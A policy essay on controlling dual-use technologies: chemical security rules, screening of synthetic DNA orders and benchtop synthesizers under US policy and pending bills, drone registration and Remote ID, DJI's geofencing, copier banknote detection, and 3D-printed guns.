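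The lapse also stopped the government from checking workers' names against its terrorism database, which companies cannot do themselves. Jen Easterly, then the agency's director, told Bloomberg Law in August 2023 that the risk grew every day. Kelly Murray, the agency's head of chemical security, wrote in the post *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that, for the first time in 15 years, the country had no regulatory programme of this kind.

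The regulated companies want the programme back too. In *Congress Must Act*, the American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, calls it an important tool against terrorism. Companies rarely campaign to be regulated, so their support suggests they found the vetting valuable and the burden acceptable. But both the agency and the industry had an interest in describing the programme as a success, and neither has shown how many thefts or attacks it prevented.

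As of December 2026, Congress does not appear to have renewed it. The agency still offers security help through a program called ChemLock, but participation is voluntary.

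## Synthetic DNA: screening orders as prices fall

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. Synthetic DNA is used in vaccines, cancer treatments and diagnostic tests, but it could also help someone build a dangerous virus. Many suppliers therefore check both the order and the customer. They have an advantage over shops that sell explosives precursors, because a sequence gives clues to what the DNA can do, while the chemicals do not show what a buyer intends. But the checks rely on skilled staff, whose time has not become cheaper as the price of DNA has fallen.

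DNA and RNA are nucleic acids, long chains of units called nucleotides. DNA has four kinds of nucleotide, and their order determines which proteins a cell can make. Some laboratory work needs chains of only a few dozen nucleotides, while a gene often has more than 1,000.

### A thousandfold fall in price

Scientists first built an infectious virus, poliovirus, from synthetic DNA in 2002. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), the experiment showed that gene synthesis was a dual-use technology, and private organisations then began working to prevent its misuse. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of making that virus at more than $10 per nucleotide. The price has since fallen more than a thousandfold. A thousandfold fall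 from $10 per nucleotide cuts the cost of a 1,000-nucleotide piece of DNA from $10,000 to $10. A fall of that size in just over 20 years means the price halved about every two years.

Baum and colleagues estimate that the number of people with the skills to build a virus from synthetic DNA has grown from dozens to many thousands. That is still a tiny share of the people who could afford the DNA.

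Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers showed that they could recreate the virus from its published sequence without a sample from a patient, as Hoffmann, Diggans and colleagues (2023) recount in *Safety by design*. This can speed up work on a new disease, but it also means that locking up samples is no longer enough to control access to a virus.

Baum and colleagues say that no credible and accessible pandemic virus is publicly known today. They worry about future discoveries, because some research programmes look for potential pandemic viruses and publish their genomes. Governments can make whatever DNA they want in their own laboratories, so screening is mainly a way to stop individuals and small groups.

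### How a supplier checks an order

*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) reports that suppliers usually verify a customer's identity when the customer opens an account, and check the delivery address and payment method with each order. Many suppliers refuse to ship to a home or a post office box.

Software then looks for "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, share a database compiled from official lists of dangerous organisms. The software compares both the ordered DNA and the proteins it would encode with known sequences. Because dangerous and harmless organisms have many genes in common, the software usually flags a stretch only when its closest match comes from a listed organism.

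A person reviews each flagged order, and Hoffmann and colleagues say this typically requires a PhD in bioinformatics or similar training. The reviewer works out what the sequence does and whether that fits the customer's stated purpose, publications and institution. Sometimes the reviewer has to ask the government whether the order needs an export licence.

Many of the flags are false alarms, often caused by "housekeeping" genes, which keep a cell running and play no direct part in disease. Some researchers still want suppliers to treat these genes as sensitive when they come from a listed pathogen, so not everyone agrees on what counts as a false alarm.

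Rose and colleagues report that software flags about 5% of orders and that reviewing a flagged order can take several hours. A company with 100,000 orders a year would have to review 5,000 of them, nearly all from harmless customers. At three hours each, the reviews would take 15,000 hours a year, enough to occupy eight or nine full-time specialists.

Suppliers have no agreed definition of a legitimate customer. A university scientist with many publications is an easy case, but it is less clear whether a company registration is enough for a new diagnostics firm. Resellers may not want to name their clients, and researchers often share accounts or give DNA to colleagues. Rose and colleagues suggest that a second person, preferably the institution's biosafety officer, should approve sensitive orders. This would make it harder to misuse a respectable laboratory's account.

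### Careful suppliers at a disadvantage

Suppose that a reviewer costs $60 an hour, a figure invented for illustration, and spends three hours on each flagged order. If the software flags 5% of orders, the average cost of review across all orders is:

*review cost per order = 5% × 3 hours × $60 = $9*

The table shows what happens to a company's costs as an order becomes cheaper to make.

| Cost of making the order | Average cost of review | Total cost | Review as a share of the total |
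|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $9 | $10,009 | 0.1% |
| $1,000 | $9 | $1,009 | 0.9% |
| $100 | $9 | $109 | 8% |
| $10 | $9 | $19 | 47% |

Cheaper DNA has put companies that review orders at a serious disadvantage. When an order cost $10,000, no customer would have changed supplier to save the $9 cost of review. When an order costs $10 before review, a company that skips this step can charge little more than half as much as a careful competitor and still cover its costs.

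The actual effect is probably less extreme. Customers may respond to lower prices by placing larger orders, which spreads the cost of review over more DNA, although a larger order also contains more that the software could flag. Big companies often have higher profit margins and can pay for review more easily than small ones.

Better software that flagged 2.5% of orders instead of 5% would reduce the cost of review to $4.50 per order, or 31% of the total in the bottom row. Hoffmann and colleagues also suggest passing reviews to specialist firms, paying companies to screen or making screening compulsory. They argue that a legal requirement would need wide international adoption, because a law in one country could send customers to cheaper suppliers abroad.

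Baum and colleagues, some of whom work for the foundation behind the system, describe SecureDNA, a free automated screening system that is meant to work without human review. It looks for exact matches to short stretches of DNA that appear in controlled sequences or their predicted variants, but not in known harmless sequences. The developers report very few false alarms in a trial on 67 million nucleotides of DNA made by suppliers in the United States, Europe and China.

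Automated screening also has to protect both the customer's design, which may be commercially valuable, and the list of controlled sequences, which may itself be sensitive. SecureDNA converts the order and the list into coded values that it can compare without revealing the originals. The supplier learns only whether there is a match. It also receives a dated record proving that it screened the order. That record could matter in court because, as Rose and colleagues point out, it is unclear who would be liable if screening failed.

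The share of the market that already screens depends on whether one counts DNA or suppliers. Baum and colleagues estimate that consortium members screen about 80% of the DNA that companies make worldwide. But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found publicly identifiable screening at only 69 of more than 700 suppliers. Both figures can be right if a few large companies make most of the DNA, and some of the other suppliers may screen without advertising it. For oversight, the number of suppliers matters more than their sales, because a customer refused by one can order from another. Tests have also found gaps in the screening that companies already do.

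### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

Benchtop synthesizers let a laboratory make its own DNA. In 2023, according to Hoffmann and colleagues, the newer devices mostly made pieces of 30 to 80 nucleotides, but the technology had the potential to exceed 300. Specialised companies still make most synthetic DNA, especially long pieces.

A company that sells DNA can check each order, but a company that sells a synthesizer may check the buyer once and never learn what the machine makes. Other people in the buyer's laboratory can use the machine, and the buyer can resell it to someone the manufacturer would have refused.

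The manufacturer can keep some control by building safeguards into the machine. Rose and colleagues recommend that a synthesizer screen every sequence before making it, require each user to log in, and stop working if it detects tampering. The machine also needs regular refills of chemicals, many of which only the manufacturer sells. At each refill, the manufacturer can check that the machine still belongs to a registered customer, but only as long as nobody else sells a substitute.

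Screening can take place online or inside the machine. An online check can use the latest list of dangerous sequences, but it needs a connection and may expose the laboratory's designs. A machine that screens on its own can work offline, but its list may be out of date and is stored in equipment the owner can open. Frequent updates matter more here than for a copier that recognises banknotes, because scientists keep discovering new pathogens.

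In February 2026, Baum and colleagues wrote that most benchtop DNA synthesizers did no screening. They argue that software alone can't stop someone who controls the hardware, and they want tamper-resistant parts that prevent synthesis from starting until the machine receives a valid screening result.

### The American policy of November 2026

A US government advisory board recommended screening synthetic DNA orders in 2006, and the health department published voluntary guidance in 2010. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that would require scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy from suppliers that followed it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

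The replacement, NSTM-6, came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main rules. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers".

To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. It must also use a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, has verified. These systems will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report any concerns they cannot resolve.

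The 50-nucleotide rule covers many more orders than earlier guidance did. The Center for Health Security (2025), a research group at Johns Hopkins University, says the 2024 framework told suppliers to check orders in stretches of 200 nucleotides, with a change due in October 2026. Most ordered sequences are shorter than 200 nucleotides. Short sequences are also more likely to resemble something dangerous by coincidence, so the rule could increase both the number of orders to screen and the share that raise a false alarm. If that share doubled from 5% to 10%, the average cost of review in the earlier example would rise from $9 to $18.

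NIST's role is the biggest change from the earlier system, which relied largely on suppliers' written promises about their own screening. The agency will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test suppliers and screening systems by simulating attempts to misuse them. These tests should show whether screening works in practice.

The 2024 framework's provisions on benchtop machines covered their sale. NSTM-6 also requires the machines to reject any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, and allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

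A recipient that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy also invokes the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise purchases, though it may also make them overcautious.

The policy takes effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027. Its main weakness is that it covers only federally funded work, so companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen.

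Unlike a national law that binds only domestic suppliers, a funding condition applies to the buyer, so a funded laboratory can't avoid it by ordering from a cheaper company abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. Companies that serve both funded and private customers may also find it simpler to screen everyone. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and may gain business from people who dislike the delay if it doesn't screen.

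### Bills and foreign rules that go further

Congress could close this gap by regulating sellers directly. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741 on 29 January 2026, according to AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), covers anyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesizers to people in the United States, including resellers of the machines, regardless of who pays for the customer's research.

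The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would have to review them at least every two years. It would audit suppliers and test them at random intervals. A supplier that failed would get time to fix the problem before facing a lawsuit, with damages of up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company. The bill would also let suppliers offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks.

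H.R. 10197, a House bill introduced on 31 August 2026, also aims to improve the security of DNA and RNA synthesis. It is with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. Neither it nor S. 3741 has become law. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. It also wants the combined bill to cover American suppliers' sales to foreign customers, which S. 3741 leaves out.

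Large American DNA companies have endorsed screening legislation for the whole market, partly because they already pay to screen orders and a law would impose the same cost on competitors who don't. Support extends beyond the industry. In June, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), signed by scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials, called for compulsory screening and record-keeping.

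Other governments have chosen different approaches. The table combines the American measures with the foreign ones that Zakaria and colleagues describe.

| Place | Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSTM-6 | Makes federally funded buyers use certified suppliers | Adopted, fully in force from October 2027 |
| United States | S. 3741 | Would make everyone selling to people in the country screen | Bill before the Senate |
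| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of 2024 | Sets expectations for checking customers, sequences and benchtop machines | Voluntary |
| European Union | European Biotech Act | Would require screening, reports of suspicious transactions and screening in benchtop machines | Proposed in December 2025, still a proposal in June 2026 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Would create a system for approving suppliers, with offences for breaking the rules | Still a bill in June 2026 |

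The EU proposal resembles the EU's rules on explosives precursors, which also require sellers to report suspicious transactions. New Zealand would regulate suppliers more like licensed businesses. Britain's guidance is easier to update than a law, but companies can ignore it.

No international rule requires every supplier to screen DNA orders. In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published the first globally negotiated technical standard for screening, but countries do not have to adopt it. Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues (2026) write in *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* that the treaty banning biological weapons has no detailed rules for suppliers or benchtop machines. They want a shared minimum standard, with training and shared infrastructure for poorer countries. If scientists and suppliers in those countries cannot afford to comply,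 the scientists could lose access to DNA or the suppliers could lose customers.

### Old machines, other routes and the cost of compliance

Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed NSTM-6 but doubted it would be enough, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of SecureDNA's developers, said it would make DNA harder to misuse.

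Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace old machines but does not require it. Laboratories often keep working equipment for years, so machines without controls will remain in use long after October 2027. This gap in the rules should shrink as old machines wear out, and checks on refills could narrow it sooner. But once new machines block suspicious jobs, old ones could become more attractive to people who want to misuse them.

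Gronvall also objected that the policy concentrates on synthetic DNA when there are other ways to make a dangerous pathogen. Scientists can alter existing DNA without ordering a new sequence. This limits the protection screening can provide, but blocking an easy method can still stop people who are unable to use a harder one, though it is unknown how many. Gronvall considers screening necessary and also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural outbreaks too.

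The burden on researchers is more certain than the security benefits. Esvelt expects the policy to create a great deal of work for university biosafety officers, and legitimate customers will wait longer when software flags their orders. Zakaria and colleagues cite studies of the UK and the EU that found screening could be worth its cost even after allowing for such concerns. Those results depend partly on estimates of how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do, and there is little data on either.

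Funders of biosecurity work also recognise that screening could burden science. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests, and DNA to remain cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers. The first goal is much more ambitious than a comparison with today's estimate of 80% suggests, because it counts companies rather than the amount of DNA they make.

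The most immediate problem may be funding for NIST. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy warned that the agency has a lot to do in a short time without knowing whether the money will come. If testing falls behind, the government will have to delay the rules, certify suppliers without thorough checks or leave scientists with too few approved suppliers. A separate House bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, would authorise $5 million a year for NIST's work in this area. The bill reached the Senate on 21 July 2026, according to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50. Even if the Senate passes it, Congress would still have to provide the money in a spending bill.

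## Consumer drones: registering and identifying millions of devices

Anyone can buy a drone for a few hundred dollars and use it to film a wedding or inspect a roof. The same drone could drift into an aircraft's path, drop drugs into a prison or carry an explosive. A DNA supplier can learn something about the risk from the sequence a customer orders, but a drone shop can't tell where a customer will fly. The United States has therefore tried to identify drones and their owners after the sale.

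### How drones became consumer products

Most consumer drones have four propellers and steer by spinning some of them faster than others. An onboard computer keeps the drone level by reading motion sensors hundreds of times a second and correcting each motor, which no human pilot could do quickly enough. Satellite positioning holds the drone in place when the pilot lets go of the controls.

Smartphone makers' huge orders brought down the prices of the kinds of sensors, cameras and lithium batteries that drones use. In 2013 the Chinese company DJI began selling a ready-to-fly drone, the Phantom, for $679. Flight software also removed much of the need for skill. Model aircraft hobbyists had often learned over months at clubs with safety rules, but a Phantom's owner could fly it on the first day.

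### Registering owners

The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American air safety, introduced drone registration in December 2015. It feared that "hundreds of thousands" of new drones would start flying over the holidays, according to the National Law Review. Hobbyists had to give their name and addresses, pay $5 and mark each drone with the number they received. Those who didn't register risked fines and up to three years in prison. Within months, registered drone owners outnumbered the 320,000 registered manned aircraft, The Robot Report noted.

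John Taylor, a hobbyist in the Washington area, sued without a lawyer over the FAA's drone registration rule. Under a 2012 law, the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". Kavanaugh (2017), in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, wrote for an appeals court that registration plainly broke this law, even if it might improve safety. The rule had imposed fees, paperwork and penalties on people who had never had to deal with the agency. About 760,000 hobbyists had already registered, according to Kelley Drye's *That Won’t Fly*.

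Congress restored the rule that December. Taylor had also challenged the FAA's 2016 operating rules for small drones, but he lost in July 2018 in *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Garland, 2018). In October 2018 Congress repealed the 2012 protection for model aircraft.

The table shows official counts reported by the Flight Safety Foundation in *U.S.-Registered Drones Now Number 1 Million* (2018), DroneXL (2022) and the FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025).

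| Date | Hobbyist registrations | Commercial and other registrations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 878,000 | 122,000 | 1,000,000 |
| March 2022 | 529,820 | 324,874 | 854,694 |
| November 2025 | 371,334 | 466,179 | 837,513 |

In February 2021, the FAA's count of hobbyist registrations suddenly dropped by 60% and its commercial count by 27% (DroneXL, 2021). Registrations expire after three years, and Rupprecht (2021), an aviation lawyer, concluded that the FAA had previously been counting every drone ever registered. The drop therefore does not mean that most hobbyists had stopped flying. More recent declines seem to be real, since more hobbyists let their registration lapse in 2024 and 2025 than signed up.

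The FAA registers hobbyists by owner rather than by aircraft, as it does for commercial drones, so it has to estimate how many hobby drones are in use. Its 2026 forecast of emerging aviation does this by combining the register with a survey of owners. For 2025, after ten years of registration, the main estimate is 1.55 million, with a low estimate of 0.41 million and a high estimate of 1.93 million, nearly five times the low one.

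Hobbyists do not have to register drones that weigh 250 grams or less. DJI designed its popular Mini drones to weigh just under that limit. In ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study for the FAA, drones this light made up 32% of those that researchers detected and could sort by weight.

### A digital number plate

Nobody on the ground can read a number on a drone 300 feet up. Remote ID, which the FAA compares to a digital number plate, addresses this by making the drone broadcast its identity:

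1. At least once a second, the drone sends out an identifying number, its position, height and speed, and the location of the pilot's controls. It uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Owners of older drones can attach a module that sends the take-off point instead of the pilot's location.
2. A phone or sensor within range picks up the signal.
3. Anyone who receives it can see where the drone and its pilot are, but only the FAA can match the number to a registered owner.
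4. A police officer who wants the owner's name asks the FAA for it.

The FAA issued the rule in January 2021 and began enforcing it fully in March 2024. Drones without the equipment may fly only at approved sites, which clubs and schools can apply to set up.

The FAA originally proposed that drones send their data over the internet as well as broadcast it locally. That would have let authorities follow flights across the country, but it would also have created a central record of where people flew. After strong public opposition and because of technical problems, the FAA kept only the local broadcast. ASSURE cites an estimate that receivers pick up the signal about 3 nautical miles away in towns and 7 in the countryside. Even at the longer range, covering the whole country would take at least 17,000 receivers, and no national network exists. *Field Evaluation of Remote Identification Broadcast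 Performance* also found that equipment did not always perform as its makers specified.

By April 2025, owners had listed Remote ID equipment for 50% of commercial registrations and 31% of hobbyist ones. These figures don't show how many drones were broadcasting, and some of the drones without equipment may no longer fly.

GAO's *Drones* (2024) examined whether police could use Remote ID. Auditors interviewed 23 law enforcement and drone groups, too few to represent the whole country. State, local and tribal police knew little about Remote ID, and one agency said it would be useful but did not know how to use it. The FAA had 25 agents to handle requests for owners' names, and they also worked on matters such as drug smuggling. They typically replied within 48 hours, but most drone flights last less than 35 minutes. An officer with a receiver could still find the pilot, but only while the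 drone was flying and broadcasting.

The FAA was building a system to give police direct access to owners' details, and the Department of Homeland Security was working on an app to connect to it. Neither project had a timetable, and both agencies accepted GAO's recommendations to set one.

Privacy advocates object that Remote ID lets strangers see where the pilot is standing. Tyler Brennan, who ran a business selling racing drones, argued in court that constant tracking was an unreasonable search. An appeals court rejected the challenge in 2022, partly because drones fly in public view.

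Some drone companies told GAO that a local broadcast is inadequate for managing delivery traffic. Others face competitors who ignore the rule. Rupprecht Law found that 62% of about 7,500 registered aircraft from DJI and three other makers appeared not to comply. Makers that follow the rule have higher costs, as do DNA suppliers that screen their orders.

### DJI removes its no-fly zones

A manufacturer can also program a drone to stay out of certain places. The drone compares its satellite position with a stored map and will not take off in a restricted zone or stops at the edge of one. DJI introduced such limits in 2013, when there were few formal rules. Fortune (2015) reported that by late 2015 DJI was adding temporary restrictions, such as those around stadiums during events, but that some smaller makers had not yet fully implemented limits.

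ASSURE's data on height suggest that a limit built into a drone's software can work well. Drones may generally fly no higher than 400 feet, but 22% of the 6,037 flights with height data went above that, some perhaps with permission. DJI's app had a default limit of 1,640 feet. The researchers recorded 51 flights that peaked between 1,600 and 1,650 feet, compared with about ten in each of the 50-foot bands just below, and only one flight that went above 1,650 feet.

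The study detected only drones that broadcast Remote ID, so it would have missed pilots who switched off both the broadcast and the height limit. Software for removing DJI's height limits is available online.

In January 2025 DJI replaced its enforced no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss, as it had begun doing in Europe a year earlier. DJI (2025) explained that regulators now had their own maps and Remote ID, and that operators were responsible for their flights. Newsshooter's *DJI Drone Update Eliminates Geofencing, Allowing to Fly in Restricted Zones Unlawfully* criticised the timing, because a DJI drone had just collided with a firefighting plane over Los Angeles, though the old limits were still in force when that happened.

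The limits had never stopped all unauthorised flights. In 2019, researchers matched only 19 of 271 drone flights near one airport to an FAA approval, according to Embry-Riddle's *Most Drones in Controlled Airspace Lack FAA Approval*. Some of the others may have had a different kind of permission. Maps can also miss hazards. In December 2023, a drone hit a tour helicopter using a makeshift landing area in Daytona Beach, Florida. The helicopter landed safely with about $60,000 of damage.

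Enforced zones probably stopped mainly careless pilots, since determined ones could remove the limits or buy another brand. Careless pilots are also the most likely to dismiss a warning. Nobody appears to have measured how many more of them now enter restricted areas.

DJI could make this change for most of the market at once. Its drones made up more than 96% of those researchers detected in a later study, according to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*. That share may be too high, because home-built drones are less likely to broadcast. DJI was free to withdraw its limits because they were voluntary. Unlike the makers of copiers that block banknote copying, it had no agreement with other manufacturers.

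### Gatwick and the operator nobody found

On the evening of 19 December 2018, staff at London's Gatwick Airport reported a drone near the runway. Repeated sightings disrupted the airport for about 33 hours, affecting about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. The airline easyJet put its costs at £15 million.

Police arrested a couple, released them without charge and later paid them £200,000 in compensation. The police ended their investigation in September 2019 without identifying an operator. They considered 109 sightings credible, but no verified photograph emerged, and some people doubt that there was ever a drone. The airport still had to close the runway because it could not rule out a drone.

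Britain did not start registering drone owners until November 2019, but a register would probably not have helped. Police could have used it only if they had recovered the drone or read its number, and if the operator had registered. Remote ID would have the same weakness, because someone planning to close an airport can switch it off or build a drone without it.

Officials at the US Justice Department told GAO that Remote ID may still help them separate registered drones from unregistered ones whose pilots may intend harm. How much it helps depends on how many innocent pilots comply. Suppose that 1,000 innocent drones and one hostile drone fly near an airport in a month, and the hostile one does not broadcast. If 31% of the innocent drones broadcast, police have 691 silent drones to investigate, compared with 11 if 99% broadcast.

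### Powers to stop a drone

Airports and police have therefore turned to equipment that can find a drone without its operator's cooperation. Radar, cameras and radio receivers can detect a drone, and other devices can jam its signals or take control of it. But American law treats a drone as an aircraft, and jamming can disrupt phones and aircraft navigation. For years only a few federal departments had clear authority to use such devices. In a separate 2024 report, GAO recommended that Congress consider changing the law for airports.

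In December 2025 Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act, which extended these powers to trained state and local police and prison officers. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, waived its usual approval rules so that suppliers could sell these officers devices from an authorised list, according to sUAS News' *FCC Takes Quick Action to Support Implementation of SAFER SKIES Act* (2026).

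The main shortage is now training. Officers must qualify through a single FBI centre in Huntsville, Alabama, before they may disable a drone. *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026), a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce, says only 46 agencies had trained staff by July 2026. The country has roughly 18,000 police agencies. The Chamber wants more training sites, along with safeguards against interference with lawful communications. A bipartisan group of 29 governors has also asked for more training, Walsh (2026) reports in *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*.

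On 9 November 2026 the Transportation Department announced a process for federal agencies to evaluate and deploy counter-drone equipment together while limiting risks to civil aviation. The department cited no specific new threat, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026). But the war with Iran had shown how destructive cheap drones could be. Newsweek cites an Associated Press count of more than 115 drone or missile strikes that damaged bases and other sites containing American equipment.

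Wider powers also worry people who use drones to document the authorities' work. DroneLife reports that civil liberties and photography groups have asked an appeals court to review an FAA flight restriction, even though the agency has withdrawn it. The groups say the restriction raises free-speech questions for drone journalism.

### Restrictions on foreign makers

The United States has also begun to restrict who can supply drones. In December 2025 the FCC added foreign-made drones and important parts to a list of equipment it considers a security risk. New models on the list cannot get the radio approval they need for sale in the country. The FCC exempted some equipment in January 2026, and owners can keep flying models it had already approved.

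Officials worry that Chinese drones could send sensitive data to China and that the United States depends too heavily on one foreign industry. The restriction does little to prevent misuse by owners, who can do as much harm with an American drone. It could also make built-in limits harder to arrange if many smaller makers replace DJI, although American regulators would have more power over domestic companies.

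Beijing has gone much further by restricting ownership. According to DroneLife, new rules ban people from keeping private drones anywhere in the city from 15 November, and owners were selling theirs before that date.

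## Banknote copying and 3D-printed guns: controls built into machines

Many colour copiers block the copying of banknotes, and New York and California have passed laws that could lead to 3D printers that block the printing of guns. Both are built-in controls, like the no-fly zones that DJI put into its drones and later removed. The aim is to prevent one harmful use of a general-purpose machine without affecting its other uses. Central banks and manufacturers have done this with banknotes for decades, but it is unclear whether anyone can do it reliably with gun parts.

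### Counterfeiting without a printing press

Counterfeiters once needed printing plates, a press and the skill to use them. Colour copiers, which became common in offices around 1990, made most of this unnecessary, and home scanners and inkjet printers later cut the cost to a few hundred dollars. According to the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, digital equipment produced less than 1% of the fake notes detected in the United States in 1995 and nearly 40% in 2002.

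Many of the new counterfeiters were amateurs. A gang with a press had to print in bulk to cover its costs, so police could sometimes seize the stock before it reached the shops. Someone with an inkjet printer could make $200 in fake notes in an evening and spend them the next day.

### How machines recognise money

Central banks control the design of their notes, so they can make them easy for machines to recognise. From the mid-1990s many added a pattern of small circles that colour copiers could detect. The public heard little about the pattern until 2002, when Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, described it.

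The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group developed a separate system for computers. Its software checks an image for features of a protected note and blocks processing if it finds them. In March 2004 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, announced that several large makers of computer equipment and software had adopted the system voluntarily. It added that the software could not track what people did with their computers.

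Adobe added the detector to its image editor, Photoshop, in 2003 without telling customers, who discovered it a few months later. Some disliked finding secret code in a program they had paid for, and others had lawful reasons to work with pictures of money. American law allows one-sided colour illustrations of banknotes that are much larger or smaller than real ones, but the software could not distinguish a picture meant for an advertisement from one meant for a forgery. The complaints soon died down, probably because few people need to edit pictures of banknotes.

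### Dots that identify a printer

Many colour laser printers and copiers also print a faint pattern of yellow dots on every page. The dots encode the machine's serial number and often the date and time. Xerox developed the technique in the 1980s to reassure governments that feared its colour copiers would help counterfeiters. If police recover a forged note, they can read the dots and ask the manufacturer who bought the machine.

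Because the dots are used for tracing, they help only after someone has made a forgery. They are also of little use against the many amateur counterfeiters who use inkjet printers, which generally do not print the dots.

The dots affect everyone who prints in colour, including people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Most users knew nothing about them until *PC World* reported on the practice in 2004. In 2017, a leaked National Security Agency document appeared online with the dots still visible. The dots may not have helped identify the source, Reality Winner, because the FBI said it found her by checking who had printed the document and who had contacted the news site.

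### What happened to counterfeiting

The digital share of counterfeits kept rising after the detection system arrived. The Secret Service attributed almost 60% of the $88.7 million in fake currency recovered in the United States in 2013, or about $53 million, to inkjet and laser printers. The system did not end home counterfeiting, but it may have prevented some, since the rising share does not count people who gave up when their software blocked them.

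Counterfeits have remained rare overall. Federal Reserve economists Ruth Judson and Richard Porter estimated in 2012 that at most about one in 10,000 US banknotes was fake.

Better notes have also helped to limit counterfeiting. The United States introduced watermarks and colour-shifting ink in 1996, and a $100 note with a woven blue ribbon in 2013. A copier can reproduce the picture on a note but not the way its ink changes colour when the note is tilted. A cashier can therefore still catch a forgery that the copier failed to block.

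Counterfeiting fell much more sharply in Canada. The Bank of Canada counted 470 counterfeits per million notes in circulation in 2004 and fewer than 50 by 2010. During those years it issued notes that were harder to copy and trained shop workers to check them, while police pursued large counterfeiters. The detection software was spreading at the same time, and nobody can say how much of the fall it caused. It probably mainly discouraged casual offenders, who would not look for another way after a machine blocked the copy.

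### The Liberator and its files

A 3D printer builds an object in thin layers from a digital design. The number of printers worldwide has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to over 3 million, and some now cost only a few hundred dollars, according to industry figures in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026). At that rate, the number has doubled roughly every two years.

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, and his group Defense Distributed published the design of the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded it about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to take the files down, because posting them might count as exporting a weapon without a licence. The government had made the same argument against Phil Zimmermann's encryption program 20 years earlier.

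Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and lost its first attempts to have the restriction suspended. In 2018 the government agreed to let the group publish. Several states sued, and a federal judge blocked publication the day before it was due to begin. In 2020 the government moved control of most gun design files to the Commerce Department, which requires a licence to post ready-to-print designs online. A federal appeals court let the transfer go ahead in 2021.

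These cases decided what Defense Distributed could lawfully publish, but they could not remove the copies people already had. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's analysis of the state's printer bill, *AB 2047* (2026), says that the Liberator design became widely available and that later printed guns have been much better.

States have also restricted the files for printing guns. New Jersey banned their distribution, and Defense Distributed challenged the ban on free-speech grounds. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court ruled in 2026 that computer code is inherently functional, so anyone claiming constitutional protection must show that the code expresses ideas. The ruling gives publishers less protection than the encryption rulings of 1999 and 2000. A federal court in Florida followed the same reasoning in a case about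 California's law.

### Most unmarked guns came from kits

American manufacturers must put a serial number on every gun, and licensed dealers must check each buyer's background. Privately made "ghost guns" have no serial number, so police cannot trace them to a buyer. Police recovered about 1,600 of them in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to Justice Department data reported by Lieb. The figures cover only guns that police submitted to federal authorities, so part of the increase may reflect better reporting.

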